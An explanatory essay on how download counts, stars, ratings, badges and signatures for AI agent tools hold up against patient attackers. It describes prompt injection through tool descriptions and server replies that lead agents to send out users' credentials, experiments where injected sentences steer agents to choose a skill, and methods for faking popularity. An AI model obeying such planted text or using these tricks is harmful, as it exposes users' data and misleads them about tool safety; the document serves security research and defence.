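# Can publisher reputation for AI agent tools withstand patient attackers?

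## Agent tools, registries and the patient attacker

Publisher reputation is the evidence that a software catalogue displays about the people behind a program: how long they have published, how many users they have, and whether anyone has checked who they are. App stores and package registries have relied on it for years. It now matters for AI agents because they extend their abilities with third-party tools, whose publishers are mostly strangers to the agents' users. The usual advice is to consider the source. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* recommends installing "only from trusted sources" and auditing anything else before use. This leaves users to decide which sources to trust, often with only the visible facts about a publisher as evidence. Those facts may well expose a careless attacker, but it is harder to detect one who behaves well for a year or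 buys the account of somebody who did.

### Agents, MCP servers and skills

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often without a person approving each step. The model produces only text. When that text contains a request to run a function, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. "Agent tool" here means third-party software or instructions that an agent can use. The two main forms are MCP servers and skills.

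An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from November 2024. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) illustrates the steps with a flight booking. The user talks to a host, the application that contains the language model. A client within the host requests a list of tools from the booking system's server. The server returns FlightSearch, SeatSelection, Reservation and PaymentProcessor, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. The host adds the names and descriptions to the model's prompt, the model picks FlightSearch, the client sends the call, and the results come back as more text for the model to read. Some servers run on the user's machine, while others run on the publisher's machine and the client connects to them over the internet.

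A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. The one required file, SKILL.md, has a name and a description at the top and instructions below. According to the standard's website, Agent Skills, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill at startup, reads the full instructions when a task matches a description, and then follows them, running the bundled scripts where needed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out a gap in this last step, where a script's output enters the model's context but its source code never does. A script that converts a file could therefore also copy the user's passwords without the agent seeing the code that does it.

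### How a tool travels from publisher to agent

A registry is a public catalogue where people and agents find and install tools. The publisher is the account that lists a tool there, and control of that account can pass to someone else.

The official registry for MCP servers stores descriptions of servers, not their code, according to the Model Context Protocol's page *The MCP Registry*. Each description points to a package on npm (the main registry for JavaScript), PyPI (its Python counterpart) or Docker Hub, or to the address of a remote server. Publishers must prove control of a GitHub account or an internet domain, which then forms part of the server's name. The registry leaves security scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. These marketplaces may add user ratings and their own scans, as *MCP Registry Aggregators* explains. So a user may find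 a server in a marketplace that took the entry from the official registry, which points to code on npm. The marketplace, the official registry and npm can each show their own facts about the publisher, and the npm account need not belong to whoever controls the registry name.

Skills often take a shorter route. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. A publisher uploads a folder or links to one. Three scanners then examine the skill, an automated reviewer combines their findings into a verdict, and the skill enters the catalogue, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 in June, 91 days later. Of the June listings, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment.

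### Why a tool has the user's own access

A local MCP server is an ordinary program running under the user's account. Errico and colleagues note that a command such as "pip install slack-mcp-server" runs a stranger's code with the user's full permissions, which cover files, browser cookies and the settings where developers keep passwords and access keys. The user may think they are only connecting an agent to Slack. In late 2025, when Errico and colleagues wrote, common clients, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, ran such servers without a sandbox by default. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends sandboxing but does not require it.

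A remote server cannot read the user's disk directly, but the agent often can, and the server's replies go into the agent's prompt. Errico and colleagues built a demonstration with two tools. One returned software documentation, as promised. The other accepted feedback and replied with a request, worded as company policy, to gather the user's configuration files and send them back through the same tool, which an agent with access to those files could do.

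According to Li and colleagues, the user reads and approves the actions that a skill declares, but installing the skill grants it every action the agent can take. The skill can then use the undeclared actions in every later session without further approval. Which actions the agent can take depends on the program that runs it. The same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code unless the user switches on Claude Code's isolation.

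### Three families of publisher signal

A publisher signal is any visible fact about a publisher or its tools that someone uses as a reason to trust them. Most signals fall into three groups.

A publisher's track record is its visible history, such as account age, number of releases and absence of incidents. ClawHub once required only a very short one. Li and colleagues report that during ClawHavoc, a malware campaign in early 2026, the registry accepted uploads from any account more than a week old.

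Counts and ratings include downloads, stars and reviews, which a marketplace may also use to rank its listings. A typical count is an MCP server's monthly downloads on npm. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) matched such figures to 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in its dataset, and cautions that they measure installations rather than use. A coding agent that sets up a new virtual machine can add one to the count without calling the tool.

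A badge is a mark that a registry gives after some check. *Skilldex* (2026), which presents a registry and package manager for skills, reserves "verified" for skills that Anthropic officially publishes. The registry's maintainers assign this label by hand. All other skills are labelled "community", and neither label blocks installation. A badge differs from a claim in the publisher's own text, where anyone can write "verified" or "official", as ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* warns. Even a real badge covers only what somebody checked. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) notes that code signing attests to a file at the time of publication, and that cryptographic keys establish who operates a service, not how well it performs.

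### The patient attacker and its neighbours

A patient attacker behaves honestly, or acquires an honest history, to exploit the resulting trust later. The strike is the moment a trusted tool first does harm, usually through an update or a delayed trigger. It affects the installed base, meaning the machines or agents that already have the tool and will receive its next update. In one such attack, an MCP server for the email service Postmark began copying users' mail to its publisher in 2025. In another, a contributor to the xz compression library earned maintainer rights over about two years before planting a backdoor. Li and colleagues also cite the security company Snyk, which found skills that started out harmless but were structured to receive a malicious payload once enough people had installed them.

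Security researchers usually call these cases "rug pulls". *ETDI* (2025) defines a rug pull as a provider maliciously altering a tool after the user has approved it, and gives the example of a wallpaper tool that starts searching the user's documents for financial keywords while keeping its old name and version number. The term is broader than "patient attacker" because it also covers a publisher who changes a tool an hour after approval without having built any reputation. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) comes closer to the patient version, in which the attacker waits until important work depends on the tool.

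Three other attacks resemble this one but call for different defences. The first is a look-alike name, which relies on confusion about who the publisher is. Errico and colleagues found both "slack-mcp-server" and "slack-mcp-server-v2" on PyPI when Slack had no official server. They do not call either package malicious, but users could not easily tell from the install command that both were unofficial. Checking the publisher's history carefully can expose a look-alike, but a patient attacker builds a good history so that users who check it will trust the tool.

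A disposable upload is malicious from its first day. The attacker opens an account, reaches as many victims as possible before the registry removes the tool, and expects to lose the account. Signals that take time to earn should work fairly well against this kind of attack.

Breaking into an honest publisher's account is the attack most similar to the patient attacker's. The account's history is real, the publisher never agreed to anything, and the payload reaches users as a routine update. To users it looks exactly like a patient attacker's strike, and it defeats the same signals. The intruder needs a stolen password or access token rather than months of honest work, while an attacker who buys an account needs money.

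Being able to create accounts easily gives attackers two more tactics. One is to use Sybil identities, which are many accounts that one party controls and presents as independent. These shorten the wait by faking the users that an honest publisher would need time to attract. Li and colleagues cite the security company Mitiga, which observed automated accounts downloading malicious skills in bulk and posting positive reviews of them. The other tactic is whitewashing, which means dropping a name with a bad reputation for a new one, so that the attacker loses less when caught. Li and colleagues assume an attacker can do this freely with skills, since no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity.

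### Three decisions, three tests

A signal can guide three separate decisions. The registry decides whether to list a tool and how high to rank it. The agent, or the person running it, decides whether to install the tool. The agent then keeps accepting updates or stops, a decision that tends to be made by default. Li and colleagues note that approval of a skill attaches to its identity rather than to a particular version, so new content inherits the old approval. With MCP servers, a single line can determine both installation and updates. A typical command in *How are AI agents used?* specifies whichever version of a browser-control server is the latest when the command runs. A signal good enough for ranking search results may still provide very little evidence about whether today's update is safe.

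Three tests apply to every signal. The first is how much money, time or effort it takes to obtain the signal dishonestly. The second is whether the signal lowers the chance of harm, so that publishers strike less often through tools that have it than through tools that don't. The third is whether it limits the loss if a publisher does strike. That loss depends on exposure, the most that users can lose if a given publisher strikes now.

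When users move to one popular tool, the chance that their tool is used in an attack can fall while the damage from a successful attack rises. In an invented example, ten thousand machines are split evenly among a hundred obscure tools, each with a 2% chance of being used in an attack within a year. The expected damage is 200 machines, and each attack reaches 100. If every user instead follows the download counts to a single popular tool with a 0.5% chance, the expected damage falls to 50 machines, but an attack reaches all 10,000. Controlling that tool also gives an attacker a hundred times as many machines as controlling an obscure one, which is a reason to target it, so the chance may not stay at 0.5%.

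### What older software can and cannot teach

Records of agent tools go back only about two years, which is too short to show much about attackers who wait. Package registries, browser extension stores and app stores have longer records and work in a similar way. Accounts can change hands, the catalogue is public, counts and badges are visible, and updates reach existing users with little or no review by those users. Many MCP servers are themselves npm or PyPI packages. Voice assistants offer a smaller precedent. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills that found weak vetting and publishers who changed the software behind a skill after approval.

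Agent tools differ from these older cases in ways that mostly favour the attacker. A tool's description acts as instructions because the agent reads it as part of its prompt, whereas an app store description is advertising read by a person. Errico and colleagues give the example of a description that directs the agent to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to a "diagnostic tool" before every use. Since the names and descriptions of all installed skills load at startup, text placed there can influence an agent that never activates the skill. An attacker can therefore strike by adding one sentence to a description, without changing any code that a malware scanner could flag.

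Remote servers can also change without a release. An npm package gets a new version number when its code changes, and the Model Context Protocol registry likewise freezes the metadata of each published version. But if that metadata only gives the address of a remote server, the publisher can replace the program at that address at any time without changing the registry entry. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list of tools to change over time and recommends, but does not require, that the server notify the client. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, states that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

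Often no person is watching when an agent picks a tool. The protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself, and it recommends but does not require that a human be able to refuse a call. Someone browsing an app store might hesitate over an unfamiliar publisher or a three-day-old account. Li and colleagues explain that an agent choosing among its installed skills compares the user's request with each skill's name and description, both written by the skill's author. The comparison includes nothing about the publisher unless a developer has added it.

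## Download counts, stars and ratings

When a registry receives a request for a file, it sends the file and adds one to the download count. Before the total reaches an agent, the registry may discard repeat requests, combine the total with other figures to rank its search results, and return the ranking to the agent as a score. An attacker can interfere at each of these steps, usually for very little money.

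### From a request to a search result

npm discards very little. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that automated mirrors copy each newly published package to dozens of servers around the world, and that npm leaves these copies in its totals. It advises developers to read the totals as a rough indication of popularity and not as a number of users. The same goes for any marketplace that shows npm downloads beside an MCP server.

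ClawHub filters downloads more strictly. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*, a security company's account of an attack it staged on the registry in early 2026, describes two checks on the ordinary download route. ClawHub blocked any address or user that sent too many requests, and it counted at most one download of a given skill per address or user per hour. These checks stop someone from inflating the count by running a download command in a loop on one machine, but they do much less against a patient attacker with many machines. A hundred addresses that each fetch a skill once an hour would add 2,400 downloads a day and pass 20,000 in just over eight days.

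The total then enters the ranking. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, give ClawHub's search score as the sum of three terms:

score = lexical match + vector match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The lexical match measures how much the words of the search overlap with those of the listing. For the vector match, an embedding model turns the search and the skill's text into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The logarithm makes the download term grow more and more slowly, because each tenfold increase in downloads adds roughly the same amount. Saha and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, so the table gives the download term for the two usual bases. The figure of 579 is the average they found in a random sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills.

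| Downloads | Added to score (natural log) | Added to score (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 579 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

In either base, the first 100 downloads add more than going from 579 to 20,000 does. An attacker with a new skill therefore gets most of the benefit from a small number of fake downloads, which are also the hardest to notice. Five addresses could produce 100 downloads in twenty hours without breaking the hourly rule. Larger totals still matter when people sort skills by popularity on the website, because that order depends on the raw count.

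### Raising the score with text

The other two terms measure text that the publisher writes. To test how much this helps a publisher, Saha and colleagues downloaded 100 real skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. They added a string of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to each skill's SKILL.md file, roughly 1% of the file's average length. At each step, a small language model generated continuations of the string, an embedding model measured how close each version of the file was to a search term such as "travel", and the program kept the four best candidates. One of the resulting strings begins "Translate Travel Navigator Language Skills Quiz", which a person would not mistake for documentation.

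The altered file outscored its original in 86% of cases when scored only on vector similarity, using an OpenAI embedding model. It reached the top ten 80% of the time when ranked against the 20 leading skills in its category.

Saha and colleagues then added the download term in two tests, both run on their own reconstruction of the score rather than the live registry. In the test for an average listing, they gave the attacker's skill 579 downloads, and it won 74.14% of its comparisons. In the harder test, they gave the attacker no downloads. They collected the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, followed their download counts for an hour, and compared an altered version of each skill under the same formula. The altered versions won 94% of the comparisons at launch and 40% an hour later.

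The formula may explain why the advantage shrank so quickly. The added text raised the vector match by 16.4% on average, so a skill that starts with a match of 0.4 (an invented value) would gain about 0.07. One or two downloads add the same amount if the formula uses a natural logarithm, and about six do if it uses base 10. A new skill that collects a handful of downloads in its first hour can therefore overtake a rival that relies on keywords alone. The download count gives some protection against publishers who stuff their files with search terms, but an attacker can overcome it by supplying a few downloads as well.

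A high score only gets a skill onto the list from which the agent chooses. In a separate experiment, Saha and colleagues gave agents two copies of the same skill, one with an extra sentence in its description. Some of these sentences exaggerated the skill's abilities or told the agent to pick it. Others imitated a good reputation by stating that the skill was actively maintained or trusted by cybersecurity teams. Across four language models, with 2,000 trials each, the agents chose the copy with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if the sentence had no effect.

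All four kinds of sentence worked, although exaggeration and direct orders worked best. In the paper's printed examples, the altered copy also has "-pro" added to its name, which may account for part of the preference. Even so, the result is evidence that agents don't weigh reputation sensibly, since a publisher can get some of the benefit of a track record by claiming to have one.

### Two demonstrations on ClawHub

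Two security researchers' projects tested the whole path on the live registry, from a false count to code running on strangers' machines.

Jamie O'Reilly, the founder of the security company Dvuln, carried out the earlier one in January 2026, when the registry was still called ClawdHub. He published a skill named "What Would Elon Do", advertised as a way to think and make decisions like Elon Musk. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, anyone who ran the skill saw a message saying they had just been harmlessly hacked. O'Reilly later wrote in *wed*, under the name orlyjamie, that the original skill only sent an anonymous signal so that he could count how often it ran.

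O'Reilly then needed the skill to look popular. In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, he explains that he requested the download address in a loop. The registry had no rate limit at the time and did not check for repeat downloads by the same person. The count passed 4,000, the skill topped the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment. "Users see a high download count and assume popularity equals safety", he told The Stack, adding that the website encouraged them to sort by downloads.

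By March, ClawHub had the rate limit and the hourly rule, but Silverfort found a way around both. ClawHub runs on Convex, a framework in which programmers mark each server function as internal or public. Only the server can call an internal function, while anyone on the internet can call a public one. ClawHub's programmers had left the function that adds one to a skill's download count public, apparently by mistake. The function did not check who called it or how often. A caller needed only the skill's identifier and the server's address, both visible in the traffic between ClawHub and an ordinary browser.

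Silverfort built a skill that let an agent manage Outlook email and schedule meetings. A function in its script, "send_telemetry", sent the user's name and the machine's full network name to a server that Silverfort controlled. ClawHub did not identify the skill as malicious. Silverfort then sent more than 20,000 requests to ClawHub's unprotected download counter, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over the next six days, Silverfort's server recorded about 3,900 executions, including some inside public companies, from more than 50 cities.

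The team also asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for handling email and calendars. The agent searched ClawHub, which returned the name, identifier, summary and score of each result. It picked the planted skill and gave the skill's top score as the reason. The score combines popularity and relevance in a single number, so an agent cannot determine how much of it comes from downloads. An agent instructed to ignore popularity would still be influenced by it through the ranking.

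Silverfort reported the flaw on March 16, 2026, and the OpenClaw team fixed it in under 24 hours. The fix closed the shortcut, but an attacker who spreads requests over many addresses can still use the ordinary route, subject to the hourly rule.

Neither O'Reilly nor Silverfort measured how much of their success came from the false count. Silverfort did not publish an identical skill with an honest count for comparison, and a useful Outlook skill might have found some users anyway. The 3,900 executions also cannot be counted as 3,900 victims, because one agent can run the same skill many times. Both projects do show that faking a high count takes little work. Each used a short script to reach a leading position on the registry, spending at most an afternoon on inflating the count, and real users followed.

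### Bought stars

GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code, lets users mark a project with a star. Many developers treat the number of stars as a sign of quality, and marketplaces for agent tools often display it. Merchants sell stars openly. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists sellers found through a web search in July 2024, with prices from $0.10 to about $2 per star, minimum orders of 20 to 100 stars, and delivery times from "instant" to a month.

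Their detection program, StarScout, searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One is a throwaway account that stars a single project and does almost nothing else. The other is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same projects at about the same time. To find these groups, StarScout looked for clusters of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which every project received stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days. Sellers of stars find this pattern hard to avoid because they reuse accounts and have promised customers quick delivery.

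Hao He and colleagues found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. They then set aside projects for which these stars made little difference, since some sellers' accounts also star famous projects to look normal. This left 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign. The practice grew sharply in 2024. In July of that year, 16.66% of projects that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign.

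To estimate how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues tested it on a known malware operation that used fake stars. StarScout found 81% of the operation's 847 projects and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. False alarms are harder to measure because nobody outside the fake-star trade knows for certain which stars are fake. As indirect evidence, He and colleagues found that about 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars.

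Most of these fake-star campaigns have little to do with patient attackers. About 84% of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days, and the names of the deleted ones suggest malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots. Only 229 of the projects had packages in a registry such as npm or PyPI. Hao He and colleagues found no case in which fake stars helped someone persuade a trusted project's maintainers to give them access, as the attacker did with the xz library.

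One example that does fit is a project with 197 suspected fake stars, which began as an ordinary machine learning repository. Its owner added a link to malware six months after creating the repository. A year later, 175 of the stars were still there. At the listed prices, all 197 would have cost about $20 to $400.

StarScout's detection rate probably overstates how well it would detect a patient attacker, because the test case was a large, fast operation. The program keeps a project on its final list only if the project received more than 50 suspected fake stars in at least one month. Somebody who buys 40 stars a month for a year stays below that threshold. One seller with a minimum order of 20 charges $0.12 per star, so the 480 stars would cost about $58, no more than if they were bought all at once.

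### Pumped downloads

An attacker can raise a package's download count on npm without downloading it, because npm counts downloads by mirrors. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes attackers who uploaded 428 harmless versions of a package in two hours. Three days later, when the package had more than 30,000 downloads, they uploaded a version with malicious code. They eventually published 724 versions and collected about 50,000 downloads. ReversingLabs attributes the traffic to automated mirrors, scanners and bots, which fetch every new version of every package. Tenable's figures average about 70 automatic downloads per version in both periods.

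The method also produces a long list of releases, so it improves two publisher signals at once. In this case, anyone who checked the dates would have seen 428 releases in two hours. A patient attacker could spread the same number over a year, at little more than one a day, and end up with a similar download count and a package that looks well maintained.

Others simulate downloads directly, without using mirrors. Safety's *Russian Hackers Manipulate npm to Make Realistic Packages* (April 2025) reported ten malicious packages whose publishers had manipulated their figures to show millions of downloads. Free software for doing this is available on npm itself. Socket's *npm-increaser-downloads* lists one such tool, which has 252,000 weekly downloads. Its author describes it as raising a package's popularity "through nefarious means".

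O'Reilly describes inflated installs on Google Play and fake reviews on Amazon as older forms of the trick he used on ClawHub.

### Whether false counts change what people install

The best available experiments suggest that developers sometimes ignore these numbers, which would make all of this matter less. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) report two field experiments from 2023 on real Python packages.

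For the first experiment, Shen and colleagues randomly chose 100 of 622 new PyPI packages to receive extra GitHub stars. Acquaintances starred all 100, and 25 of the packages also received 50 stars each from a merchant. The median package with bought stars ended up 69 stars ahead of the untreated packages. The researchers followed downloads until October and found no difference between the groups. The starred packages also didn't attract more contributions or user reports. At a later check, the median star count of the packages with bought stars had fallen from about 70 to 22, probably because GitHub had removed the bought stars.

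In the second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,823 packages 100 times, while 19,142 similar packages served as a comparison. The median count for the treated packages rose from about 20 to 100. The gap between the groups stayed at 72 to 75 downloads for four months, about what the script had added. It would have kept growing if the higher count had attracted real users.

So a modest boost did nothing for the typical package. The averages are much less certain because a few very popular packages dominate them, and Shen and colleagues cannot rule out large effects on a small number of packages. They also kept the boosts small for ethical reasons. Adding 80 downloads to an obscure package is a much weaker intervention than Silverfort's 20,000.

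A study of GitHub's records by He and colleagues found a compatible result. In their statistical model, a 1% increase in a project's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. After two months, the association turned slightly negative. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month. They warn that the fake stars may not have caused these changes, since people who buy stars may also neglect their projects.

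The experiments on Python packages and the demonstrations on ClawHub differ in more than the size of the false counts. ClawHub uses the count to rank search results, so a false count affects even users who ignore the number. Shen and colleagues deliberately kept their boosts too small to make a project trend on GitHub. Who chooses the package also matters. A developer who adds a package to a project has to deal with any problems it causes, and can read the documentation and check recent changes first. Shen and colleagues expect less of this scrutiny when a coding agent selects and installs packages on its own, and they propose experiments in which agents choose between packages with varied counts. Silverfort's agent, which gave the score as its reason, is a single example of the behavior that worries them. It seems that small false counts rarely persuade careful people, and that large ones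 work when a ranking or an agent relies on them without such scrutiny.

### Ratings on a blockchain

Ratings should be more informative than download counts, because a rating records what someone thought of a service after using it. The largest public collection of ratings for AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reviews on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. These ratings are for agents that offer services to other agents, not tools that a user installs, but some of those services are MCP servers.

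Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, covering 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. The system forbids an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it, but an owner can get around this rule by opening a new wallet. Anyone else can rate an agent without proving they have used the service.

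The standard's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings, which are not limited to a fixed scale. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, an attacker can move the average to t with one rating of (n + 1)t − nm. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 would reach 90 with one more rating of 130. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

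If the system capped ratings at 100, the attacker would need n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect ratings, rounded up, which is four in the same example. Most agents have so few ratings that the cap hardly helps. The median agent on each blockchain needs only one more perfect rating to reach 90. Submitting a rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee, and Xiong and colleagues put the median fee between a quarter of a cent and six cents. The median agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in payments, but that is still 259 times the cost of moving its score.

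To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first funds. A new wallet needs a small amount of cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain records which wallet sent it. They flagged a group of reviewers as Sybil identities when the group's first funds came from the same wallet, directly or through other reviewers. They then removed the flagged ratings and checked what remained.

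| Blockchain | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents | Agents left with no ratings | Median cost of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 1,559 | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 4,310 | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 28,592 | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Shared funding suggests common control but doesn't prove it. A cryptocurrency exchange that pays many customers from one wallet would look like a common source, and so would a platform that gives its users their first funds. Xiong and colleagues exclude funding from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), which removes some of these cases but not necessarily all, so the flagged shares could be too high. They could also be too low, because the test misses an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source.

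Other evidence supports the suspicion. Reviewers in the largest groups went through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores and labels. On each blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that the agents' usual payment system requires.

Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think the pattern looks like automated mass rating, which may have had several motives. The motive makes little difference to someone choosing an agent, because most rated agents on two of the three blockchains would have no ratings left without the suspicious ones. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable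 payment and limiting the influence of each source of funds. Both measures are part of wider research on reputation systems that resist Sybil identities.

### What a genuine count measures

If a registry could remove every false download, the remaining count would show use, though sometimes less than it appears to. For *npx confusion*, the security company Aikido looked for npm package names that other projects' instructions told people to run but that nobody had ever published. It tracked placeholder packages under 128 such names, and they drew 121,539 downloads in seven months. The packages had no content to evaluate, so none of those downloads reflected a judgement about them.

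People's experience of using a tool is some evidence against crude malware, since they are likely to complain about a program that breaks things on its first day. Quiet malware can go unnoticed for longer. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a malicious ClawHub skill that had 7,743 downloads when a researcher identified it, and whose publisher returned under a slightly different name within a day of its removal. Another malicious skill, described in JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception*, collected more than 5,000 downloads in under three weeks. Some of those downloads may have been fake, but even thousands of downloads did not mean that anyone had examined either skill.

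Even an accurate download count offers limited protection against a patient attacker, because every download before the attack is of a version that worked as promised. Ten thousand satisfied users are good evidence about the versions they ran, but much weaker evidence about the next version, which the publisher can write to target those users.

The users counted in a tool's genuine downloads are also the users a malicious update would reach. The count is therefore a rough measure of exposure as well as a source of reassurance. This gives registries a reason to rank popular tools higher and also to examine their updates more strictly.

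Total downloads are a poor guide to exposure because they don't fall when people remove a tool. ClawHub's *Wed*, a listing for a copy of O'Reilly's skill, showed 14,900 downloads alongside "1 current" and "2 all-time". The two smaller figures apparently count installations, so an update to that skill would have reached one machine.

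## Verification badges and signatures

A registry awards a badge after a check, so an attacker cannot get one by having a script request a file repeatedly. The check may cover the publisher's name, legal identity or record, or the quality of a single tool. Most registries do not repeat the check when the publisher releases an update, which is when a patient attacker usually strikes.

### What each badge checks

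The official MCP registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in a server's name. Domains are written in reverse in these names, so example.com becomes com.example. Model Context Protocol describes how a publisher proves control of a domain. The publisher generates a pair of linked keys and places the public one in the domain's DNS settings (the public records that direct traffic to it) or in a file on its website. When the publisher logs in, a program signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. To publish under a GitHub organization's name, a person must now be one of its owners, whereas ordinary membership used to be enough.

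This stops a stranger from listing a server under com.slack, but it doesn't control what the server does. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the entries as publishers' "self-reported information" and advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, is a useful comparison because its extensions run with the editor's permissions, much as a local MCP server runs with the user's. Its verification badge, a blue check mark beside the publisher's name, once required little more than a domain. ReversingLabs quotes the researcher Ilay Goldman's warning that a publisher "could buy any domain" and register it to get the badge. Microsoft now also requires the publisher's domain and extensions to have been in good standing for at least six months, according to its *Security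 and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025). Microsoft's *Publishing Extensions* states that changing the publisher's display name revokes the badge, so a publisher cannot earn it under one name and display it under another.

The malware check is separate. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* describes antivirus scans of every new extension and update, along with a trial run in a sandbox. The first time users install an extension from a publisher, the editor also asks them to confirm that they trust the publisher, rather than a particular version of the extension.

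Chrome's extension store has two badges. Google's *Discovery on the Chrome Web Store* states that a publisher automatically receives "Established Publisher" after verifying its identity and building a record of compliance with the store's rules, and that a new developer needs at least a few months to do this. For the "Featured" badge, members of the Chrome team evaluate each extension by hand, using Google's criteria of a pleasant and intuitive design, current programming interfaces, respect for users' privacy and a clear store page. Developers cannot pay for either badge. Both may raise an extension in the search results, so they can affect users who never look at them.

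Google estimates that nearly 75% of the store's extensions meet the conditions for the Established Publisher badge, so the badge cannot narrow the choice much. Suppose that one extension in 100 is malicious, that 75% of honest extensions have the badge, and that malicious ones have it half as often. About one in 200 extensions with the badge would then be malicious. But patient attackers will have the badge about as often as honest publishers do, so it does nothing to screen them out. VS Code's check mark used to be so rare that its absence was hardly a warning. The security company Koi Security once counted about 45,000 publishers, of which only 1,800 (4%) were verified.

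Apple and Google Play ask for a developer's legal name. Organizations must also supply a D-U-N-S number, an identifier that the data company Dun & Bradstreet assigns to businesses.

Docker assigns trust levels to the publishers in its MCP catalogue and records which version of the source code each server came from. ClawHub, another catalogue of agent tools, uses scanners to assess a skill's contents, which does not establish who published it.

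| Mark | What it checks | Cost to a patient attacker | Repeated at each update? | How the publisher loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the official MCP registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain | A free account or a cheap domain | Yes, but a remote server can change without a new entry | Loss of the account or domain; the registry can also remove an entry |
| VS Code check mark | Control of a domain, six months' good standing | A domain and six months | No, although a malware scan covers each update | Changing the display name, or a ban |
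| Chrome Established Publisher | Identity and compliance record | An identity and a few months | No, it depends on the publisher's standing | Unresolved violations of store policy |
| Chrome Featured | Design, technical practice, store page | A well-made extension | The manual review comes before the award | Removal of the badge or the extension |
| Apple and Google Play identity checks | Legal name or registered business | A real, borrowed or bought identity | No, the stores review app updates separately | Closure of the developer account |

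### How signatures and provenance work

Signing starts with a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The publisher uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature, then distributes the signature with the file. The user's software keeps a copy of the matching public key, a practice called pinning. When an update arrives, the software computes the new file's hash and uses the public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if someone has changed the file since the publisher signed it, or if the signature was made with a different key.

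A provenance attestation also records where the file came from. The publisher keeps the source code in a repository, and a build service fetches one commit, a recorded state of that code. The service turns the code into a package, computes the package's hash, and signs a statement listing the hash, the repository, the commit and the build instructions. Anyone who downloads the package can check that it matches the statement and then read the source code at that commit. Docker uses a simpler method, recording a commit for each server in its catalogue and copying the commit's identifier into the finished package, where a single command displays it.

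These measures work well against outsiders. If a thief steals a publisher's npm password and uploads a package from a laptop, the package will lack a valid attestation from the usual build service, and software that requires one will reject the update.

Signatures and attestations protect users much less against a malicious publisher. If the publisher adds a line that copies the user's files, the build service will build it, and both the signature and the attestation will be valid. The same is true if an intruder gains enough access to an honest publisher's account to change the source code. Provenance does force the attacker to put the malicious line where others can read it, but this helps only if someone reads it before the update reaches users.

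### A signed tool that leaks documents

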